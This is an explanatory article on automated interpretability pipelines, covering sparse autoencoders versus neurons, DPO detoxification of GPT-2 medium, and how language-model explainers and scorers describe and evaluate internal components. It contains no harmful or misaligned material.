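# Automated interpretability pipelines for inspecting fine-tuned language models

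## What is inspected, and what the pipeline does

In an automated interpretability pipeline, language models write short explanations of another model's internal parts and then test those explanations against what the parts do. Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained network gets from its input to its output. Researchers used to do this by hand, one part at a time, which is impractical for a network with hundreds of thousands of parts.

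One use of such a pipeline is to find out what fine-tuning did to a model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small, selected set of texts to change how it behaves. For example, a developer might fine-tune a model to produce less abuse, see that its outputs look better, and then need to explain what changed inside it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines such a case in GPT-2 medium, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. On prompts that tend to provoke abuse, the average toxicity of the model's continuations fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on a scale from 0 to 1.

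That drop could have more than one internal cause. Training may have destroyed the mechanism that produces the insults, or it may have left the mechanism in place and only kept it from activating, in which case a small further change could bring the insults back. Lee and colleagues found that the mechanism was still in place, which they could learn only by examining the model's weights and activations.

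### The residual stream and the MLP layers

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. It turns every token into a vector, called the embedding, which a stack of layers then modifies. A final step, the unembedding, converts the result into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treat it as a communication channel in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer reads from it and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Because the stream is a sum, an inspector can ask how much any one contribution mattered.

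A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions, reading from the stream at one token and writing to the stream at another. Its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. Leaving out bias terms and a rescaling step, one layer does this to the stream x:

x_mid = x + Att(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The MLP is a collection of neurons. Neuron number i has a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i, and both are weights that stay the same whatever the input. Writing x for the stream as it enters the MLP, the output is

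MLP(x) = Σ_i m_i v_i, where m_i = σ(k_i · x)

The dot product k_i · x measures how well the stream matches the neuron's key. The activation function σ turns that match into the neuron's activation m_i. In GPT-2, σ is a smooth curve that stays near zero for negative inputs and rises almost linearly for positive ones. The neuron then adds its value vector to the stream, scaled by m_i. GPT-2 medium has a stream of 1,024 numbers and 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each, for a total of 98,304 neurons.

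In this formula, fine-tuning can change what the neuron adds, by changing v_i, and how often and how strongly the neuron adds it, by changing m_i. Even when the neuron's own key stays the same, m_i can change because earlier layers now produce a different x. An inspector who compares only the weights of a suspicious neuron will miss this change.

### Polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders

Neurons are often poor units to explain, although they are the obvious choice. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, a mix that no short explanation will fit. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and usually attribute them to superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction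 that runs across many neurons.

The geometry allows this because, although a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts occurred all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. This arrangement causes interference, since the presence of one concept looks like a faint presence of its neighbours. The interference is tolerable as long as few concepts occur together, so rare concepts are the natural candidates for superposition (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

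A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a separate network that takes an activation vector x from the model and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i, where f_i(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)_i

Each d_i is a direction of length one, and f_i(x) is its activation on the token at hand. Together they make up a feature. The matrix W and the offsets b and c are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

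‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x)

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second penalises activity, so that most features stay at zero on most tokens, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and studied most closely a dictionary of 4,096 features. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, a summary of the work, lists separate features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

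Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether a model really consists of the features an SAE finds or whether those features are a convenient description after the fact, and they had found no single satisfactory measure of whether an SAE is working. They also showed that superposition cannot be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. For example, a model might have one on-off neuron and four equally common concepts that never occur together, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training pushes the neuron toward firing for two concepts even though nothing is in superposition. SAEs remain in use, and Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes them as a valuable tool and presents a new variant.

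Neurons, attention heads and SAE features are all components, the general word for an internal unit that one can explain separately.

### Fine-tuning by preference

In supervised fine-tuning a model learns to imitate sample answers. Preference methods use pairs of answers instead, because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a reward model on those judgements. It then trains the language model to earn high reward, less a penalty for drifting away from the original. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue the same objective with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, minimises this loss:

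L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

In this formula, x is a prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one (w and l for "win" and "lose"). The term π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, gives to answer y after prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting model. β controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to the reference. Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), unrelated to the σ of the MLP. E is the average over all pairs in the data.

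When training starts, the two models are identical, both ratios equal 1, and the loss for each pair is log 2, about 0.693. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to about 0.626. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs the model still ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model can degenerate.

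The derivation explains why the reference model appears at all. Under the older objective, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where r is the reward. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Here Z(x) is a normalising sum that takes a great deal of computation. Bradley and Terry's standard model of human preferences depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels, leaving the DPO loss. The ratios in this loss still include the penalty for drifting. Lee and colleagues suspect that this penalty is why DPO changed the weights of GPT-2 so little.

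The dataset for detoxifying GPT-2 contained 24,576 preference pairs. Each prompt was a sentence from Wikipedia, the preferred answer was GPT-2's ordinary continuation, and the rejected answer was a continuation steered towards toxicity with a classifier.

### Measuring detoxification

Detoxification is any method that lowers a model's rate of abusive or hateful output. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) separates methods that train the model further from methods that only change how it chooses words during generation, for instance by blocking a list of swear words. Only further training changes the weights, which a before-and-after comparison can then detect.

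Their data set became the usual test. It holds about 100,000 sentences from web pages, drawn equally from four bands of toxicity, and the first half of each sentence serves as a prompt. The model writes 25 continuations per prompt, and a toxicity classifier scores each one. For years that classifier was nearly always Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, which defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Researchers summarize the scores as expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest score among the 25, averaged over prompts, and toxicity probability, which is the chance that at least one of the 25 reaches 0.5.

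| GPT-2 small | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Probability, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| After further training on non-toxic text | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

So even after detoxification, nearly a quarter of the non-toxic prompts produced something toxic within 25 tries.

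Lee and colleagues used a shorter test, the average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts known to provoke extreme output. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. A check like this is necessary because a toxicity classifier will rate gibberish as non-toxic. DPO raised perplexity modestly, from 21.7 to 23.34.

Perspective has biases and blind spots, and Jigsaw will end the service on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) still used it, while *TriEval* (2026) uses a language model to judge the outputs. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights.

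### Probes, lenses, patches and steering

A probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations to detect some concept. Its weight vector serves as a direction for that concept. Lee and colleagues trained a toxicity probe on GPT-2's last-layer residual stream, using a set of 561,808 labelled comments, and it classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly. A probe's accuracy can show that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

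The logit lens interprets an internal vector by projecting it onto the vocabulary, as if it were the final output. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT* and warned that it reveals only part of what the activations hold. Lee and colleagues used it to track the probability of a swear word across GPT-2's layers on 295 prompts that lead the model to output that word. The probability rose most steeply at MLP layers. Applied to a single value vector, the lens shows that neuron 770 of layer 19 promotes several obscenities along with "garbage" and "trash". *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the method unreliable on some other models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

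Activation patching replaces chosen activations in one model or run with those from another and measures how the output changes. An inspector might run the original and the detoxified GPT-2 on the same prompt, copy the activation of neuron 770 from the original into the detoxified model, and measure how far the probability of an obscenity rises toward its original level.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations during generation, or subtracting one. When Lee and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the probe's direction from the last layer of the original GPT-2, toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.245 without retraining.

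### The stages of the pipeline

The core of the pipeline comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, but the vast majority scored poorly.

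For a fine-tuned model, the full procedure has six stages:

1. Collect activations. The inspector runs the original and the fine-tuned model on the same texts and records how active each component is on each token.
2. Explain. A language model, the explainer, receives texts on which a component was highly active and writes a short description, such as "insults about someone's intelligence".
3. Score. Another language model, the scorer, uses the description to predict where the component is active, and the inspector compares the prediction with the record.
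4. Compare before and after. The inspector looks for components whose weights, activity or explanations differ between the two models. Researchers call this model diffing.
5. Intervene. By patching or steering, the inspector checks that the components under suspicion really drive the change in behaviour.
6. Report. The inspector states what changed, how well the explanations scored, and how much of the new behaviour the interventions account for.

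Explanations that score well still need to be tested by intervention, because the score measures a correlation with the input text, not the component's effect on later computation. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons causally and found little or no causal effect for even the most confident ones.

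The stages can run in a different order. Explaining every component takes a great deal of computation, and fine-tuning may have affected only some of them, so an inspector may run the comparison first and send the explainer only the components that changed.

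## Choosing components and writing explanations for them

The first two stages of the pipeline, collecting activations and explaining them, have six steps. An inspector chooses which kind of component to explain, runs the model over a corpus of text, keeps some of the passages that activate each component, formats those passages, prompts the explainer with them, and stores the resulting explanation. Most of these steps discard information that the explainer cannot recover, so an explanation can be wrong even when the explainer performs well.

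### Neurons or SAE features

The main argument for explaining SAE features instead of neurons is that polysemantic neurons have no short description for even a better explainer to find. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper from the research group EleutherAI, starts from this premise and addresses the resulting problem of scale, since an SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to read through. SAEs can also be trained on the residual stream or the output of the attention heads, whereas neurons exist only in the MLP layers.

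*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several faults of SAEs that favor using neurons instead. An SAE only approximates the activations, which leaves an error term that nobody can interpret. Its features also split, so one concept becomes several features in a larger dictionary. Features can absorb one another too. For example, a general feature for insults might fail to activate on insults about intelligence because a narrower feature activates on those instead. Using an SAE to follow a model through further training also takes extra computation, which matters a good deal for fine-tuned models. In contrast, neuron 770 of layer 19 exists in both the original and the detoxified GPT-2, so an inspector can compare the two directly without training a dictionary first.

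None of this would help if models spread every computation thinly over all their neurons. Arora and colleagues tested whether they do, using Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and a task in which the model must choose the right form of a verb ("The secretaries near the cars have", not "has"). They estimated how much each component contributed to the choice, kept the top contributors, and replaced all the others with their average activation. Then they computed

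faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb. M is the whole model, C is the model with only the chosen components working normally, and ∅ is the model with every component fixed at its average. A value of 1 means the chosen components reproduce the full behaviour. About 200 neurons came close to 1, which matched the best results with SAE features.

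Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output vector, which the layer produces by adding its neurons' contributions together. Those coordinates needed circuits about 100 times larger. Verb agreement is a narrow task, though, and even if a small number of neurons is enough for it, a short phrase may not be able to describe each one.

Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 project on explaining neurons and now works at the AI company Goodfire, made that stronger claim in October 2026. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative. By contrast, the OpenAI project had found about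 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model had scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models.

The essay also proposes that some neurons look polysemantic because of "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron grows offshoots during training from what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers were an arbitrary mixture. If most mixtures have a history like this, there is a connection between the triggers for a good explainer to find. Cammarata concedes that the 90% figure depends on how far into the weak activations one looks and on what one counts as a single thing, and describes the audits as preliminary.

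In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In this mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on every pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one role that greatly outweighed the rest. Using descriptions written by AI agents, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage when the comparison passages were random text. This test is fairly easy because random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to.

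The replies were mixed. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because a list of what each neuron responds to does not explain how hundreds of thousands of neurons work together.

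That number is disputed. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) used the same 2.9% allowance to measure how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the count rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the larger model has many more neurons. inneratom-ai also notes that Goodfire's measurement left out an expert that is active on every token, and that including it raises the share under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%. Both objections concern the claim that neurons are sparse. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the estimate that 90% of poles have one main job, but plans a labelling study to do so.

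The closest thing to an outside check is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron contributes to the output rather than what makes it fire, and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. This doesn't rule out a neuron contributing different concepts in different texts.

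The evidence for neurons inside the MLP layers is much better than it was in 2023, but it does not extend to the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the stream needs compression far more than the neurons do, and expects superposition in the stream but not in the MLP. An inspector of a detoxified model can reasonably start with neurons, which need no training, and turn to SAE features when the change seems to lie in the stream or in attention. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

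### Running the corpus

The inspector next runs the model over a large body of text and measures how active each component is. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, and ten million tokens would yield more than four trillion activations. That is too many to keep, so the pipeline saves only a handful of passages per component.

The explanation of a component can change with the corpus that supplies the example passages. A neuron that responds to slurs may look inactive on Wikipedia, or may seem to respond to something else that activates it slightly. testingthewaters (2026) raises this objection to Goodfire's results in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, and recalls that the field set out to catch harmful behaviour that nobody had foreseen. A description that holds on ordinary web text may not hold for such behaviour. For a detoxified model, the corpus should contain both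 ordinary text and plenty of abusive text, and the original and detoxified models should be run on the same passages. Otherwise, their explanations could differ only because the examples did.

Even a very large corpus can lack the text that would activate a neuron most strongly. Tigges and colleagues had a model write new passages from their descriptions of neurons, and these passages activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

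### Which examples to keep

Pipelines usually keep the passages with the highest activations, which show the component most clearly and are where it has the most effect. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. But keeping only the top passages gives the explainer no information about the rest of the range. Suppose a neuron reaches 10 on slurs and 4 on any angry complaint. Its top five passages will all contain slurs, so the explanation will mention slurs and omit angry complaints.

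In 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested explanations of the 0.6% of GPT-2 XL neurons that GPT-4 had rated best explained. The neurons were active in 64% of the cases where the explanations predicted activity (precision), and the explanations covered only half of the cases where the neurons were active (recall).

The alternative is to sample from several bands of activation strength, which EleutherAI's pipeline offers as an option. The explainer then receives the angry complaints too, but it also receives faint activations that may mean little and fewer of the strong ones, so the explanation tends to become vague. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates weakly on other voyages and the steam engines of the period. An explainer would write "the Titanic" if given the top examples, but might write "ships and old technology" if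 given a spread, which is a worse account of what the neuron mostly does. Strong activations probably deserve priority in an ordinary model. The weak range matters more after fine-tuning, because a neuron that training has suppressed may now respond weakly to the passages that used to activate it strongly.

Top examples also hide negative activations. This was harmless in GPT-2, whose activation function never falls below about −0.17. Llama, Qwen and most other recent models use gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the stream x:

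m = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z)

The vector g acts as a gate and u supplies the content. SiLU(g · x) is close to zero when g · x is well below zero and close to g · x when g · x is large and positive, so a neuron is strongly active only when its gate is open. The sign of the activation then depends on u · x. If g · x = 3 and u · x = −4, the activation is about −11.4, and the neuron adds a large negative multiple of its value vector. If g · x is −3 instead, the gate is nearly shut and the activation is about +0.6.

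For some neurons, all the important activations are negative and the positive ones are small. A pipeline that ranks passages from the highest activation down will select passages with these small positive activations and ask the explainer to find a pattern in them. The remedy is to also collect the passages with the most negative activations and write a separate explanation for each sign. SAE features that use ReLU do not have this problem.

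### Formatting and prompting

Bills and colleagues introduced the method that later pipelines followed for this step. For each neuron, they took five top-activating passages of 64 tokens and listed every token with its activation, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10, with negative activations set to 0. When a passage consisted mostly of zeros, they repeated the active tokens at the end of the list so that GPT-4 would not miss them. The prompt contained a few solved examples from other neurons, and GPT-4 then completed a sentence stating what the neuron responds to.

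OpenAI found that explanations could be improved without changing the model under study. Larger explainer models produced better explanations on average. Explanations also improved when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its own explanation, then revised it based on the neuron's activations on them. GPT-4's explanations were still worse than those of human annotators.

EleutherAI made the method cheap enough for SAEs. Its pipeline runs with open-weight models and shows the explainer ordinary text with markers around the active tokens, instead of a number after every token. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 (less than a tenth of a cent per feature) or $8,500 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (about half a cent), compared with some $200,000 for earlier methods with Claude (13 cents). Both the models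 and their prices have since changed. Much of the saving came from scoring explanations by detection and fuzzing, which do not require a prediction for every token, rather than from generating the explanations.

Also in 2024, the research lab Transluce trained a model to describe neurons. It sampled many descriptions of each neuron, scored them by how well they predicted the neuron's activations, and kept the best. It then trained a smaller model to write similar descriptions. Transluce used this model to describe all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the model, for about $0.046 each, or roughly $21,000 in total. The descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for those by human annotators. This reverses OpenAI's finding from the year before, but the comparison somewhat favors the explainer because Transluce had selected and trained for this score,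 while the annotators had only tried to describe what they saw.

Sampling more descriptions does not help if no single description fits. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks a neuron's activations into separate meanings, groups them into clusters, and refines an explanation for each cluster by checking it against the neuron's activity. These explanations correlate significantly better with the activations than explanations written in a single pass. Tigges and colleagues instead group a neuron's activations by which other components drive the neuron and which ones use its output. This groups texts by what the neuron does in them, so different kinds of text can share a group and similar texts can be separated.

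### Describing what a component promotes

All the explanations so far describe what activates a component. For an inspector who wants to know why a model produces abuse, the component's effect on the output is at least as important.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to find out how a component affects the model's output. One applies the logit lens to the component's output direction. The other, which takes more computation, artificially raises the component's activation and records which tokens become more likely. In both cases, the explainer writes a description from the resulting list of tokens. Neither method requires searching a corpus, which saves a lot of computation.

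One comparison of the methods tested how well each description predicted which texts activate a component, and how well it predicted the text the model writes when someone amplifies the component (the steering test). Descriptions based on inputs often failed the steering test. Descriptions based on outputs did better on it, and combining the two kinds gave the best results across the two tests. Descriptions based on outputs also helped to find texts that activate features thought to be dead because they had never been active on the corpus.

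Shone and Dunlap show what input-based descriptions can miss, using neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neuron helps recall two unrelated facts, the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, John, by promoting the token "John" in both cases. An explainer that sees passages about computer security alongside passages about scripture will look for a common theme and fail to find one. The neuron's published description, which came from Transluce's method, does not mention the shared name. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds its value vector with the sign reversed. A logit lens on the stored value vector would therefore wrongly place "John" among the tokens that the neuron suppresses.

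A description based on both the neuron's inputs and its outputs would be something like "negative pole: promotes 'John' when the text calls for someone or something of that name". The neuron looked polysemantic from its inputs, but it has a single function.

The same gap could mislead someone inspecting a detoxified model. In an invented example, a neuron activates on insults addressed to the model, and its value vector promotes "sorry", "understand" and "please". The explainer receives only the triggering passages and outputs "insults directed at the reader". An inspector who searches the explanations for insults flags the neuron, sees that DPO made it more active, and concludes that the training partly backfired. An explanation that included the output would be "activates on insults and promotes a conciliatory reply". Detoxification should make such a neuron more active, and switching it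 off would probably make the model ruder.

It is just as easy to overlook a neuron that promotes obscenities, because it may activate on harmless words that often come before them, and a description of its inputs would then not suggest abuse. Lee and colleagues avoided this mistake by selecting toxic neurons by their value vectors, which determine what the neurons output.

Output descriptions also have limits. The logit lens is unreliable on some models, and a component that mainly influences later components may not promote any particular words. Somewhat reassuringly, Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

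### Storing the explanation

An explanation is of little use without a record of how it was produced. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform for browsing model internals, has the largest public collection of explanations. Its page for one SAE feature of Google's Gemma-2-27B gives two, "names in categories or lists" and one that describes the Latin names of species. Different models wrote them from different prompts, and a reader who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it. Another feature of the same SAE has two explanations that agree on the name "Seth", but neither has a score.

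Neuronpedia stores the prompt type and the explainer with each explanation. One of its standard prompts includes 24 tokens around the strongest activation, so a component that depends on something a paragraph earlier is likely to get a poor explanation. For a before-and-after comparison, the record should also contain the model version, the corpus, the rule for choosing examples and the pole being explained. If any of these differs between the two models, the explanations may differ even though the component has not changed.

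Neuronpedia began in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small and later added many SAE features. In November 2026 it returned to neurons with a release covering 8.6 million of them in nine models, along with 1.3 million explanations from the community. Even if each explanation covered a different neuron, about 85% of the neurons would have none. An inspector whose model was fine-tuned from one of these nine can look up a suspicious neuron there before generating a new explanation. The entry describes the neuron before fine-tuning, so the inspector still has to run the fine-tuned model to check whether the description fits.

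## Scoring an explanation against the component's activity

An explanation can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" has perfect recall because it covers every case where the feature is active, but low precision because it also covers "bus stop". The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" has perfect precision but misses every "won't stop". A good score should fall for both kinds of error, but several popular scores barely fall for one of them.

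Four of the five main scores (simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity) measure how well an explanation matches the texts that activate the component. The fifth, intervention scoring, measures how well the explanation matches the component's effect on the model's output. Inspectors should compute any of these scores on passages the explainer never saw, because otherwise an explanation could score well just by listing the examples the explainer was shown.

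### Simulation

In the simulation method of Bills and colleagues, the scorer sees the explanation and a passage, but not the component's activations. It predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for every token. The inspector then pools the tokens of all the passages into one list and computes the Pearson correlation between the true activations a_t and the predictions p_t:

r = Σ_t (a_t − ā)(p_t − p̄) / √( Σ_t (a_t − ā)² · Σ_t (p_t − p̄)² )

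Here ā and p̄ are the averages over the list. Pooling is necessary because a component is inactive throughout many passages, and the correlation is undefined when all the true values are equal.

Suppose the true activations on eight tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 1, 0, 6, 0 and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 5, 0. Both lists average 1.875. The numerator of the correlation is 81.875 and the denominator is √(72.875 × 96.875) ≈ 84.02, so r is about 0.97. Missing the weak activation on the fifth token lowered r only slightly. If the scorer had also predicted 0 for the seventh token, r would have dropped to about 0.77. Halving every prediction would leave r unchanged, because the correlation depends on the pattern of activity and not on its scale.

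Most components are active so rarely that a random sample of text contains few activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which mix random passages with the passages that activate the neuron most. In *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) give another reason to include the top passages: a polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation across all text, but its top passages at least show whether the method would work if polysemanticity were solved. Even with top-and-random scoring, the neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL averaged only 0.147.

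A correlation treats all errors alike, whether or not they matter to the model. Bills and colleagues' alternative, ablation scoring, puts the predicted activations into the model in place of the true ones:

ablation score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(average)

D(predicted) is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after this replacement. D(average) is the same measure when the neuron is fixed at its mean activation instead. A score of 1 means the output did not change, and 0 means the predictions were no better than the mean. Ablation scoring takes a lot of computation, and Bills and colleagues found the correlation a reasonable substitute. Ablation scoring intervenes on the model, but it still tests a description of the component's inputs. It shows whether errors in that description affect the output, but not what the component contributes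 to the output.

### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, the scorer receives the explanation and a shuffled set of whole passages, some of which activate the component. It labels each passage 1 if the explanation fits and 0 if it doesn't. The usual summary is balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's accuracy on active passages and its accuracy on inactive ones. If the scorer is right about 9 of 10 active passages and 7 of 10 inactive ones, the balanced accuracy is (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.80. Random guessing gives 0.5, and so does labeling every passage 1.

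Some researchers instead report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen active passage gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting as half. It is useful when the scorer gives graded ratings, such as the probability of answering 1. With yes-or-no answers, it equals the balanced accuracy. In the example, 0.9 × 0.7 + ½ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) is again 0.80.

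Detection ignores where in the passage the component is active. In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether every marked token fits the explanation. Some passages have the marks on the tokens that activated the component, and others have them on tokens that did not. The inspector computes balanced accuracy or AUC as before.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes two features of Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 9B whose explanations score well by one method and poorly by another. The first explanation begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". It scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The scorer recognised the right words when they were marked, but such verbs occur in nearly any text, so it could not use the explanation to pick out the right passages.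 The second feature is active on web addresses that contain query parameters. Its explanation scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could distinguish a marked address from other marked text but could not predict which parts of the address would activate the feature.

The choice of passages affects the score as much as the formula does. EleutherAI used 100 inactive and 100 active passages per feature, taking ten active passages from each tenth of the feature's activation range. One feature responds to "buffer" in its strongest passages and to "buff" and "Buffy" in weaker ones. An explanation that mentioned only buffers scored 0.74 on detection, while one that covered the whole range scored 0.93. Scoring on only the strongest passages would have hidden this difference. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) computed detection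 from each feature's ten strongest passages and ten random inactive ones. Their simulation prompt also asks for one number per text, whereas Bills and colleagues asked for one per token. Scores with the same name are therefore not always comparable, and van der Ben and colleagues found that even redrawing the example passages can change a feature's score a lot.

EleutherAI also tried two variants of detection that require no answers from the scorer. In surprisal scoring, a language model reads each passage x after the explanation z and again after a neutral description z₀ ("Various unrelated sentences"). The inspector computes

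log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

and uses the AUC to measure how well this quantity separates active passages from inactive ones. In embedding scoring, a small model turns the explanation and the passages into vectors, and their similarity takes the place of the scorer's rating.

### Purity

Purity is the work of Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, and it reverses the direction of the test. In detection, the scorer uses the explanation to predict activity. For purity, the inspector treats the component's activity as a search engine for the concept in the explanation and checks what it retrieves. The scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the concept, as 0 (not at all), 1 (partly) or 2 (clearly). The inspector discards the passages rated 1, ranks the rest by activation, and computes the average precision:

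AP = Σ_j (R_j − R_{j−1}) P_j

P_j is the share of the top j passages that express the concept, and R_j is the share of all the concept's passages that are among those j. If the first, second and fourth of five passages express the concept, the average precision is (1 + 1 + ¾) / 3, or about 0.92. If the second, third and fifth express it instead, the average precision is about 0.59. On a large sample, a random ranking scores roughly the share of passages that express the concept, so an inspector should report that share too.

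Low purity means that things the explanation doesn't describe activate the component just as strongly, as happens with a polysemantic neuron. A high simulation score does not rule this out. Puri and colleagues examined Transluce's descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the 10% with the best simulation scores had lower purity than the whole sample. They attribute this to Transluce training its explainer to do well on simulation.

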